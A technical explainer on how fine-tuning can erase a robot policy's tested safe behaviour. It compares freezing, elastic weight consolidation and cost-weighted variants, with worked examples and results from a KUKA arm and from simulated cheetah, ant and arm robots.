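# Freezing safe behaviours so that fine-tuning does not overwrite them in robot learning

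## Why fine-tuning can erase a robot's safe behaviour, and what can be frozen

In robot learning, a robot gets its behaviour from training instead of hand-written rules. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network. Engineers usually fine-tune a policy that already works, which means training it further on a new task, a new robot or a new workplace. This takes much less training than starting over. But fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that also produce the robot's existing behaviour, so it can accidentally erase a behaviour that somebody tested and judged safe. Freezing means preventing training from changing some part of the system, whether a single weight, a block of the network or an entire policy.

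### Policy, reward and cost

For example, a robot arm packs boxes beside a human worker in a warehouse. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the policy sets the arm's speed. On its source task, the arm learned to slow down as a person approaches, and its operators checked that it does. Engineers then fine-tune the policy on a new task, packing more boxes per hour.

The reward is the task score, such as one point per packed box. A separate number, the cost, records safety violations, such as one unit for every time step in which the arm moves faster than 0.25 m/s with a person within 0.25 m. Engineers keep the two apart because in a single score, enough extra boxes would outweigh a near miss.

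The usual formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, a reward, one or more costs, and a maximum for each cost. The policy should collect as much expected reward as possible while keeping the expected total of each cost under its maximum, with later steps counting for less in both totals. Because the limit applies to an expected total, individual shifts can exceed it. For example, a limit of five violations per shift on average allows four clean shifts followed by one with twenty-five. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, make the same point, and add that a cost limit is meaningful only to the extent that the cost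 matches the physical hazard.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses a stricter definition of safety that doesn't rely on averages. It calls a state safety-critical if at least one action available there is unsafe. For the packing arm, these are the states with a person in reach. A policy is safe only if its top-ranked action is safe in every safety-critical state.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something else. Coursey and colleagues express the absence of forgetting as an inequality in which the current policy's expected reward on every earlier task must stay within a small tolerance ε of what the best policy for that task earned. Their definition of *safe* continual learning also requires the policy to stay within the cost limits of all the earlier tasks. A policy can meet the reward condition and still break the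 cost limits, as when an arm still packs the old boxes well but no longer slows down when it should.

### How the loss happens

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, repeatedly nudges every trainable weight in the direction that would have raised the reward in the states the robot has just visited. The algorithm doesn't check how behaviour changes in other states. If nobody stands near the arm during fine-tuning, the data contain no examples of a person nearby, so no error signal corrects the weights when the robot's response to a person starts to shift. That response is likely to shift because the network doesn't store it in separate weights.

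Fine-tuning can erase a behaviour even in a model with two weights. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy task in which an agent on a line walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. Its input is −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and the probability of stepping right rises with the score w × input + b. The agent starts with weights trained only on the walk home. Suppose one gradient step on the outward leg then raises the score there. The step changes both w and b, so the outward score rises in proportion to 1 + c² and the homeward score in proportion to 1 − c². With c = 0.1, every 1.01 units of wanted change on the way out bring 0.99 units of unwanted change on the way home. Almost the whole correction carries over to the leg that the agent is not practising,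 where stepping right is wrong. With c = 1, none of it does. In the paper's experiments, the agent forgot more when c was smaller.

Wołczyk and colleagues generalise this by splitting the states of a task into two groups. CLOSE states are easy to reach from the start, so the robot visits them constantly. The robot reaches FAR states only after it has learned to get through the CLOSE ones. If a policy is already competent on FAR states when fine-tuning begins, it gets worse at them while it trains on CLOSE states. The names refer to distance from the start of the task, not from the person, so in the packing example a worker leaning into the arm's path is a FAR state if that situation seldom comes up early in fine-tuning.

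One experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to do four tasks in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The starting policy did the last two tasks perfectly but could not do the first two. During plain fine-tuning, its success on the known tasks fell to zero while it was still learning the new ones, and recovered only slowly once it reached the known tasks again. The policy ended up with almost no advantage over one trained from scratch. Adding a penalty for departing from the old policy's actions, computed on stored states from the old tasks, raised the success rate on all four tasks in sequence to 80%.

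Two variations support the explanation. When the team put the known jobs first, so the robot practised them from the beginning, it forgot nothing. A similar penalty computed only on the states the robot was currently visiting failed completely in this setting, partly because it held the policy to the old network's useless outputs on the new jobs. Data from the states where a behaviour applies seems to be what protects it.

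In another run, the "new" jobs were the old ones with every sensor reading shifted by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused partial forgetting, and 1 wiped out the skill.

The arm can relearn a lost skill because it eventually reaches the peg again and is rewarded for succeeding. It may not relearn to slow down for a person, because the reward for fast packing does not favour slowing down. Even if the engineers record a safety cost during fine-tuning, the arm relearns this behaviour by committing the violations that the behaviour was meant to prevent.

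### How much robots forget

On real robots, fine-tuning can erase almost all of a previously learned skill. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They trained it on five single-arm tasks one after another, updating all its weights. Models trained on one task alone scored 100 out of 100 at stacking bowls and 97.5 at hanging a cup. After the fifth task, the sequentially trained model scored 20 and 0 on those two. Mixing stored demonstrations of earlier tasks into the training raised the scores to 100 and 95.

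Results in simulation are similar for this kind of training. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), fine-tuning on new tasks cut success on earlier ones from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of them falling to zero. A team from the University of Texas at Austin, KAIST and Microsoft reports in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) that one vision-language-action model's success on earlier tasks fell by about 75 percentage points without stored data from those tasks, and by almost nothing with it. They also found that a few training steps on an old task quickly restore a seemingly lost skill. For a safety behaviour, this helps only if somebody notices the loss before a person approaches the robot arm.

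In a serious counterexample, *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned large VLAs on one simulated task after another with no protection against forgetting, and performance on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points. The paper gives three reasons. Reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts shifts probability only gradually away from what the policy already does, whereas imitation pushes it towards the demonstrated actions however unlikely they were. The weights of a very large network can change in many ways without disturbing old tasks. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, keeps any one layer from changing drastically. Removing any one of the three brought back substantial forgetting. This fits the result on real arms, where Zhu and colleagues used imitation and trained all the weights. Zhu and colleagues also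 object that simulated benchmarks consist of very similar tasks, which may overlap with what the model saw in pretraining. Forgetting therefore seems to depend heavily on the fine-tuning method, and some methods largely avoid it, at least in simulation.

The experiments in this group measured only how well the robot does its tasks, not whether it does them safely. There is less direct evidence on safety. Anisimov and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy safe behaviour on the source task in grid worlds, which are small simulated mazes with deadly squares. They found the same for elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights during training. Drawing on Coursey and colleagues' work with simulated robots, Zhou and colleagues warn that a robot may lose safe behaviour even if it still performs its tasks well. Good scores on old tasks are therefore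 weak evidence that an arm still slows down.

### Three things to freeze

The smallest unit that can be frozen is the individual weight. PackNet, a 2018 method that Wołczyk and colleagues describe, freezes a subset of the weights after each task and leaves the rest for later tasks. This lets old and new tasks share one network instead of each needing its own. However, it is hard to know which weights a behaviour, such as slowing down near a person, depends on.

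Engineers can also freeze a module, a block of the network with its own job. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), developers of vision-language-action models typically freeze the part that processes camera images or tune it only lightly, mostly to preserve what it learned from web data and to save computation. Safety is not the motive. Progressive Networks, a design from 2016, goes further and adds a new set of weights for each new task. Wołczyk and colleagues note that most methods that reserve weights for particular tasks need to be told which task the robot is doing. A warehouse can tell the robot that it is packing box type B, but it is harder to tell it that a person is about to step in.

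The largest unit that can be frozen is a complete policy, kept separate from the component that continues to learn. The old packing policy might take over whenever a person comes near, or a fixed safety filter might check each proposed speed and replace the dangerous ones. Further training then cannot change how the frozen component responds to a given input, but safety still depends on whether that component gets control in time. Anisimov and colleagues add that a filter can hide forgetting instead of preventing it. The learning policy underneath may have become unsafe, and this shows only in how often the filter intervenes or when someone removes it. Zhou and colleagues therefore want robot logs to record proposed actions separately from executed ones.

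### A frozen head that speeds up

Freezing part of a network does not guarantee that the robot's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the packing arm's policy has two modules, an encoder and a head. The encoder converts the distance d to the nearest person, in metres, into an internal signal h = 2d, and the head converts h into a speed of 0.5h, in metres per second. When a person is 0.2 m away, h is 0.4 and the arm moves at 0.2 m/s, below the limit of 0.25 m/s.

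The engineers decide that the head is responsible for the safe behaviour because it sets the speed, so they freeze it and fine-tune the encoder for faster packing. During fine-tuning, the nearest person is always about a metre away. The encoder drifts to h = 5d, which raises the arm's speed at one metre from 1 m/s to 2.5 m/s. The robot packs more boxes, and the records show no safety violations because nobody came within 0.25 m. When someone later steps up to 0.2 m, h is 1.0 and the head, though unchanged, commands 0.5 m/s, twice the limit.

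*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives the general rule, in work on language models. The change in a linear layer's output equals the old input times the change in the layer's weights, plus the change in the input times the new weights. Freezing the layer makes the first term zero but leaves the second. For the arm, the second term is (1.0 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3 m/s, which is the whole increase. Wu also tested a model whose main network was entirely frozen, so that only a memory table feeding into it could change. The model kept its general abilities well, but it lost about as much on recently learned tasks as one that kept training a shared add-on throughout its layers.

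Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights, but the robot runs on the sum of those weights and a trained add-on, so its behaviour can still change. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation learning, performance on earlier tasks fell by nearly 79 percentage points, even though the original weights stayed frozen.

Behaviour can also stay the same when the weights change. If fine-tuning moved the encoder to h = 5d and the head to 0.2h, the arm would behave exactly as before at every distance. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes the same effect in trained networks, where stable behaviour can coexist with changing internal signals. Strongly anchoring the weights nearly froze those signals, but it limited what the networks could learn later. Freezing too much therefore restricts later learning, and it protects safe behaviour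 only if the right part is frozen.

Some things besides the weights also have to stay fixed. A VLA outputs scaled numbers, which stored statistics convert into movements. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping those statistics at the first task's values worked best, while letting them vary from task to task disrupted learning. The same applies to hardware. Even a fully frozen policy gives a different speed if someone remounts the distance sensor and its readings change, and a heavier gripper may need more room to stop from the same speed.

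A claim that freezing kept a robot safe depends on how the behaviour was first judged safe and on what stayed fixed during fine-tuning. The judgement may rest on a proof, a count of violations, or the assumption that a skilled policy is a careful one. What stayed fixed may be some weights, the action for a given sensor reading, or the arm's actual speed when a person is 0.2 m away.

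## Penalising changes to important weights: a KUKA arm adapted after simulation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important weights. It is a softer alternative to freezing because every weight can still change during fine-tuning. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a policy in simulation and then fine-tuned it with EWC on a real KUKA arm, recording a safety cost as well as the reward. They also repeated the fine-tuning without EWC and without the cost, so their results show what each contributes.

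### Where the penalty comes from

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC. A large network can perform equally well with many different weight settings, so a good solution for the new task is probably close to the old task's solution. The difficulty is finding it without reusing the source task's data.

Their derivation starts from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the weights, A the source task's data and B the new task's data:

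log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

Training aims to maximise the left side. The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss, and the last term doesn't depend on the weights, so all the information about the source task is in the middle term.

Nobody can compute that term exactly for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it. Training on the source task leaves the weights at θ*, a peak of log p(θ | A). The slope at a peak is zero, so nearby the curve looks like an upside-down parabola, and all that matters is how sharply it falls away. Call the sharpness along weight i Fᵢ, and ignore interactions between weights. The middle term is then a constant minus ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)². Reversing the signs gives a loss to minimise:

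L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The engineers choose λ, which sets how much the source task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the important weights. When they penalised changes to all weights equally on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, the network forgot much less of the old task but could not learn the new one properly.

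Reinforcement learning trains a robot to maximise reward, not the probability of some data, so the Bayesian argument fits it only loosely. The penalty still has a direct meaning, because half of Fᵢ times the squared change in weight i approximates how far that change shifts the policy's distribution of actions, averaged over the recorded states.

### Fisher information for two weights

Fᵢ, the Fisher information of weight i, measures how much the network's output would change if that weight changed slightly (van de Ven, 2025, *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*). To estimate it for a robot, engineers run the old policy and record its inputs and actions. For each recorded action, they compute how fast its log-probability changes with the weight and square that number. They then average the squares over the recordings.

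For example, suppose a packing arm draws its speed from a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m/s, centred on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the distance to the nearest person and x₂ is the box's measured mass. The Fisher information Fᵢ of each weight wᵢ is then the average of xᵢ²/σ². If x₁ is typically 1 and x₂ is typically 0.1, then F₁ = 1/0.01 = 100 and F₂ = 0.01/0.01 = 1. Changing w₁ by 0.1 typically changes the speed by 0.1 m/s, while the same change in w₂ changes it by 0.01 m/s. With λ = 1, the penalties for those two changes are 0.5 and 0.005.

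Now suppose the new task's loss is lowest when both weights have risen by 0.5, and grows as five times the squared distance from that point. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives a change of 5/(10 + λFᵢ) in each weight:

| λ | Change in w₁ (F = 100) | Change in w₂ (F = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

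At λ = 1, most of the adaptation happens in the unimportant weight. At λ = 10,000, neither weight moves noticeably, so the penalty effectively freezes both. Only a weight with an importance of exactly zero would still be free to change. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), which is about editing language models, proves a similar limit for a linear model, where the total weight change is at most a constant divided by the penalty strength.

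A very large λ can also make training unstable. At each step, the penalty pulls a weight back by a fraction ηλFᵢ of its displacement, where η is the step size. *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) recommends keeping this fraction below 1 for every weight. Capping it at 1 restores stability, but the capped weights then cannot move. If λ is too large, these weights can make up a significant part of the network.

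There are several ways to compute Fisher information, and they give different results. Van de Ven compared five on image classification. On the harder of two benchmarks, EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact calculation and 83.3% with a common shortcut that uses only the correct label, compared with 69.5% without EWC. On the easier one, the best λ differed between methods by orders of magnitude. So the λ of 1 that Josifovski and colleagues used on the KUKA arm means little outside their implementation. In an earlier project with the same arm, *Continual Domain Randomization*, Josifovski, Auddy and colleagues (2024) rescaled the Fisher values to between 0 and 1 so that a single λ would work throughout.

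*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) identifies a more basic problem in classifiers. When the network is confident and correct, the computed importance shrinks towards zero, so EWC gives little protection to the weights behind its best-learned answers. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that an example classified correctly with probability 1 − ε counts roughly in proportion to ε². An example at 99% confidence therefore counts about a hundredth as much as one at 90%, although later training can still make the network forget it. The KUKA policy probably avoids this problem because its Fisher information comes from actions the policy itself took, and in the formula xᵢ²/σ², importance rises as the policy becomes more certain.

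Another problem, which does apply to robots, is that Fisher information reflects how strongly a weight affects the action, regardless of whether changing that action would be dangerous. In the packing example, a recording with a person 1 m away contributes 100 to the average for w₁, and one with a person 0.2 m away contributes only 4, even though a wrong speed matters far more at 0.2 m. If people rarely come that close in the recordings, those moments contribute even less to the average. Coursey and colleagues tried to correct for this with a cost-weighted version of EWC.

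### When the reward and cost gradients conflict

EWC only holds a policy near its old weights. To make the policy avoid violations, Josifovski and colleagues added a safe reinforcement learning algorithm from *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024). The algorithm computes two gradients, or directions in which to change the weights, one to raise the expected reward and one to lower the expected cost.

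The algorithm uses the current cost to decide whether to follow the reward gradient, the cost gradient or a combination of the two. In simulation, the KUKA policy had a cost limit of 0.12 with a margin of 0.03 on either side. Training follows only the cost gradient above 0.15, only the reward gradient below 0.09, and a combination in between. Gu and colleagues added the margin because an earlier algorithm, which switched abruptly at the limit, could swing back and forth between the two goals.

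Inside the margin, the gradients may conflict, meaning the angle between them is more than 90°, so improving one objective worsens the other. The algorithm removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other and averages what is left.

Suppose one weight makes the arm faster everywhere and another makes it brake near its joint limits. The reward gradient is (1, 0), which just speeds the arm up. The cost gradient is (−1, 1), which slows it down and adds braking. Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. A plain average gives (0, 0.5), which doesn't improve the reward at all. The algorithm instead computes:

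- reward gradient: (1, 0) + ½ × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)
- cost gradient: (−1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The average is now (0.25, 0.75). The arm brakes harder near its limits and moves slightly faster elsewhere, and a small enough step in this direction improves both reward and cost. This holds for exact gradients, but on the real arm each gradient was estimated from only ten episodes.

### Training in simulation, then on the arm

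In the main experiment, a KUKA LBR iiwa 14 arm had to reach a target and balance there using two of its joints. The policy received the distance to the target along three axes and the two joint angles, and set the two joint speeds, up to 20° per second. An episode lasted at most 10 seconds, or 100 time steps. The reward at each step was the negative of the distance to the target.

The episode ended if a joint reached its rotation limit, 150° either way for the first joint and 80° for the second. The cost was then the distance to the target multiplied by the number of steps left. Safety in this experiment therefore means keeping two joints within their allowed range, and the cost does not account for people or obstacles.

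Josifovski and colleagues first trained the policy in simulation on four targets together, with 200 updates of 64 episodes each. They randomised the simulation so that the policy would work on an arm whose exact properties they didn't know. Joint stiffness and damping varied between 10 and 1,000, and the sensor readings had 20% noise. They then saved the weights and computed their Fisher information from runs in the same randomised simulation. The EWC penalty applied only to the policy network, so the separate networks that estimate future reward and cost could adapt freely.

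Then they fine-tuned the policy on one target at a time, with 10 updates of 10 episodes per target, or at most about 17 minutes of motion. For this stage they cut the cost limit to a tenth of its earlier value. They ran everything with five random seeds, both on the real arm and in a second simulation matched to the arm. After each target, they tested the policy on that target and on the other three.

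| Strategy | Fine-tuned on | EWC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | nothing | no | Hit joint limits for some targets |
| Domain adaptation | reward | no | Overshot, hit joint limits, did not recover |
| Continual domain adaptation | reward | yes | Overshot, hit joint limits, did not recover |
| Safe domain adaptation | reward and cost | no | Met the stricter limit on average, did worse on the other targets |
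| Safe continual domain adaptation | reward and cost | yes | Met the stricter limit on average, did nearly as well on the other targets |

EWC alone did not keep the arm safe. With or without it, a policy fine-tuned only for reward learned to speed up, overshot the target and ran into the arm's joint limits. One reason is that the policy from simulation already hit those limits for some targets on the real arm, so staying close to its weights could not have been enough.

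The reward formula may also have made EWC alone look worse than it would on a task whose reward already discourages violations. The reward is negative at every step, so an episode that ends early has fewer deductions. An arm that hits a joint limit half a metre from the target with 50 steps left avoids up to about 25 points of deductions. In the earlier project, Josifovski and colleagues had prevented this by subtracting the distance times the remaining steps from the reward. In the 2025 experiment, they moved that term into the cost, which two of the strategies did not use.

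Adding the cost objective fixed the joint-limit problem, partly because the arm slowed down as it approached a target or kept away from targets close to the second joint's limit. This more conservative behaviour reduced the gain in reward.

EWC reduced forgetting. Without it, the policy adapted quickly to each new target but overfitted to it, and on the real arm it started from a much worse reward whenever the target changed. With both EWC and the cost objective, the policy performed similarly on the practised target and the others. This combination was also the only strategy that improved on zero-shot transfer across all four targets. Both comparisons use the sum of reward and cost, so they don't separate skill from safety.

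To check whether the penalty had acted on the weights as intended, Josifovski and colleagues also plotted how much each of the 128 weights leading into the output layer had changed against its Fisher information. Without EWC, the changes were larger and unrelated to importance, whereas with EWC, more important weights changed less. The plot covers only the last layer of a small network, but it is consistent with the smaller loss on the other targets.

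### Slower adaptation

With EWC, the arm took longer to reach a safe policy on targets that the simulated policy handled badly. This delay is a safety problem because the arm keeps making the old mistakes while it learns. Lowering λ shortens the delay but allows more forgetting.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ACCRUE*, found the same trade-off in simulated assembly, though they measured skill rather than safety. On a sequence of peg insertion, gear meshing and nut threading, EWC reduced the final drop in success on earlier tasks from 40.9 to 22.4 percentage points, but it also lowered average success on each new task during training from 81.9% to 59.3%. At the end, the policy with EWC succeeded at 60.3% of attempts across all the tasks, compared with 68.5% for one with no protection. On a second benchmark, fitting plugs into sockets, EWC reduced forgetting from 17.5 to 6.7 points and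 new-task success from 82.4% to 70.4%.

Their method instead holds the policy to its old actions on a few stored episodes, much like that of Wołczyk and colleagues. On the first benchmark, forgetting was only 6.8 points, and the policy learned new tasks as well as the unprotected one did. If engineers can store data from the source task, penalising changes in actions may therefore work better than penalising changes in weights.

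### Grasping a box

Josifovski and colleagues also tried the full method on a harder task, in which the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box on a stand without hitting the stand or the arm's joint limits. A collision stopped the robot and added a penalty of −100. They trained the policy in simulation with the box in random places, then fine-tuned it with the box in one place, again with 10 updates of 10 episodes.

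On the real robot, grasping success rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost per time step went from −0.1 to 0 (negative is worse). In the matched simulation, success rose from 20% to 40%, with the same change in cost. If the average covers all 400 time steps of an episode, −0.1 corresponds to a collision in two of every five attempts.

These results come from five seeds, and every success rate is a multiple of 20%, which would be consistent with one test grasp per seed. If so, the real robot improved from one success in five to three in five. The comparison includes only the zero-shot policy and the full method, so it can't separate the effect of EWC from that of further training on the real robot.

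### Staying inside the simulated range

The method assumes that any change in the real robot stays within the range of conditions that the simulation covered. The Fisher information is calculated from simulated states, so it measures only how much each weight mattered in simulation. If a worn joint or a new gripper takes the arm outside that range, the penalty may protect the wrong weights. The penalty also sets no hard limit on how far the weights can move, unlike a certified region, which is a set of weight values for which every policy provably meets a stated safety condition.

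Josifovski and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect when the arm has left the simulated range, and they plan to add a mechanism for this. When they matched the second simulation to their real arm, they set the joint stiffness to 10, the lowest value in the range they had trained on, so the arm may already be close to leaving that range.

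## Protecting the weights behind low-cost behaviour: three simulated robots

Ordinary Fisher information ignores safety, so Coursey and colleagues changed the calculation to make EWC protect the weights behind low-cost behaviour more than those behind violations. They tested this method, Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC), on three simulated robots, which broke the safety rules about as much as they did with ordinary EWC. A simpler method, which subtracts the cost from the reward, was much safer, but one of the robots then rarely completed its task.

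### The robots and their safety rules

The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner with six motorised joints. At each time step, its reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and its cost is 1 if it runs faster than 3.2096 m/s and 0 otherwise. Training has eight stages of a million steps each, all with the same speed limit. The cheetah starts intact, then loses its back leg, gets it back, loses its front leg, and so on, ending intact.

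Removing the cheetah's whole back leg is a large change, but it forces the robot to crawl. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, found that after milder changes, such as a different mass or friction, a single policy could handle every stage, so there was nothing to forget.

The ant has four legs and eight joints. It goes through the same sequence, except that it loses both front legs or both back legs at once. Its speed limit is 2.6222 m/s.

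The designers of the underlying benchmark set these limits at half the top speed that each robot reached when trained without a limit, according to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), so the limits don't reflect a physical hazard. Exceeding the limit adds to the recorded cost but, as *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) points out, has no effect on the simulated robot.

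The third robot is an arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps per stage. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a random place that the policy can observe. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. An episode lasts 500 steps and continues after the mug falls, so knocking it over early leads to a high total cost.

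### Weighting importance by cost

At the end of each stage, CF-EWC uses the policy's final episode to calculate the importance of each weight i:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σ [1/(cₙ + 1)] × gₙᵢ²

Here N is the number of recorded steps, cₙ is the cost at step n, and gₙᵢ is how fast the log-probability of the recorded action changes with the weight. Without the factor 1/(cₙ + 1), this is the ordinary Fisher information. The rest of EWC stays the same, with a separate penalty for each earlier stage.

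For example, suppose the cheetah is under the speed limit in one recorded step and over it in another. Weight A affects only the action in the first step and weight B only the action in the second, each with a squared slope of 8. Ordinary EWC averages over the two steps, so both weights get an importance of 8/2 = 4. CF-EWC also gives A an importance of 4, but it halves the squared slope for the step over the limit, so B gets (½ × 8)/2 = 2.

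In the earlier example, where a new task pulls each weight 0.5 away from its old value and λ = 1, weight A would move by 5/14 ≈ 0.36 and weight B by 5/12 ≈ 0.42. The difference is small because the cost is always 0 or 1, so importance can only be multiplied by 1 or ½. If the cheetah were over the limit at every recorded step, CF-EWC would halve the importance of every weight, which is the same as ordinary EWC with half the λ.

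The mug's cost can make a much larger difference. If B affected only a step with the mug lying flat, its importance would be (8/91)/2 = 0.04, and the new task could move B by almost the full 0.5. But the factor falls very quickly at small angles. A tilt of 1°, which would hardly spill any coffee, halves a step's contribution.

The formula also uses the cost of each step separately, which can protect the wrong action. Suppose the arm knocks the mug over at step 100 and then closes the faucet correctly. The steps in which it swings towards the mug count fully, because the mug is still upright. The remaining 400 steps count for 1/91 each, so together they count for about as much as 4.4 ordinary steps. CF-EWC would then protect the careless swing and leave closing the faucet almost unprotected. Similarly, a cheetah braking from just above the speed limit still has a cost of 1, so the formula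 halves the protection for braking, even though it is the correct response.

### Subtracting cost from reward

Safe EWC, which the 2025 paper introduced, keeps the ordinary Fisher information and changes the reward instead:

new reward = reward − β × cost

In 2025, Coursey and colleagues set β to 5 so that reward and cost would matter equally. They calculated this value by dividing the highest reward of a policy trained with ordinary EWC by that policy's highest cost.

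For the cheetah, this makes speeding pointless. Running just under the limit earns about 3.2 points per step, ignoring effort. Above the limit, the robot loses 5 points, so it would have to run faster than 8.2 m/s to score higher. Its top speed without a limit was about 6.4 m/s.

Coursey and colleagues kept β at 5 for the arm, where the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. The penalty per step is 5 points for a tilt of 1° and 450 for a mug lying flat. An arm that never goes near the mug avoids this penalty but can't reach the faucet.

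### Cost, reward and forgetting

The comparison included PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not use the cost, and PPO+EWC, which adds ordinary EWC. It also included CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which is designed to keep the expected cost under a limit at each update but has no protection against forgetting. Each method ran with five random seeds.

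In the table, total cost is the cost accumulated during training on a task, divided by the number of times the robot trained on that task. Forgetting is how much reward the robot lost between leaving a task and returning to it, as a fraction of the improvement from training. For the arm, forgetting is based on success rate instead of reward. All figures are averages over the three tasks.

| Robot | Method | Final reward or success | Forgetting | Total cost |
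|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| Cheetah | CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Cheetah | PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Cheetah | CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |
| Cheetah | Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| Ant | CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Ant | PPO+EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Ant | CF-EWC | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |
| Ant | Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
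| Arm | PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| Arm | CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Arm | PPO+EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Arm | CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |
| Arm | Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

Weighting importance by cost had no clear effect on safety. CF-EWC's total cost was 2% lower than PPO+EWC's on the cheetah, 1% higher on the ant and 3% lower on the arm. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs and tasks, which had a standard deviation of about 3,400 on the cheetah.

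CF-EWC forgot slightly less than PPO+EWC on the two runners and more on the arm. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CF-EWC leaves the network freer to learn new tasks. A simpler explanation is that it weakens the penalty, because they reused the λ tuned for PPO+EWC even though CF-EWC's importance values are smaller whenever there is any cost.

Safe EWC cut the cost by 95% on the cheetah and 97% on the ant compared with PPO. Its reward was about a fifth lower, but a robot that stays under a speed limit can't get as much reward for speed. Safe EWC also had a lower cost than CPO on both robots, although the difference on the cheetah was well within the variation. Part of the gap may be because CPO was allowed a cost of up to 25, while Safe EWC penalised every violation.

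No run used the cost penalty without EWC, so it is hard to tell how much EWC contributed to this result. Two other methods, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, adjust a cost penalty automatically during training without protecting any weights. They reduced the cheetah's cost to 831 and 577, so penalising the cost probably accounts for most of the improvement. Both forgot more than Safe EWC on the cheetah but less on the ant.

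In another test on the cheetah, Coursey and colleagues added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The total cost rose to 6,423, and they concluded that the cost term was too weak compared with the other loss terms. But the reward, forgetting, cost and their standard deviations all match those of PPO+EWC to the last decimal, so the cost term probably had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to a loss doesn't change its gradient. Subtracting the cost from the reward does affect training, because PPO then makes the actions that led to violations less likely.

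### An arm that rarely finishes its task

On the arm, Safe EWC had less than a quarter of PPO's cost but succeeded only 14% of the time. Its success rate was 39% on the button, 3% on the faucet and zero on the drawer. Its low forgetting score means little because it had hardly learned anything it could forget.

Safe EWC was less safe than plain PPO even on the button task, with a total cost of 42,172 compared with 4,296. Plain PPO pressed the button every time. The variation between runs was large, but an arm that quickly learns to press the button may disturb the mug less than one that keeps hesitating around it. Safe EWC's lower average cost came from the faucet and drawer tasks, where it almost never succeeded.

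PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID did even worse, succeeding 12% and 1% of the time. The cost limit may be part of the reason. Coursey and colleagues kept the limit of 25 from the cheetah, reasoning that a tilt of 25° would be acceptable. But they define the limit as applying to the total cost over time, so a mug tilted by 25° would reach it in a single step.

For the running robots, low cost can also be a sign of poor skill, because a robot that barely moves can't exceed a speed limit. When the team mixed stored experience into PPO's training, the cheetah's cost fell to 667, but its reward was only 505, the lowest of any method. On the other two robots, training ran out of memory because of the stored data.

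### Violations when the task changes

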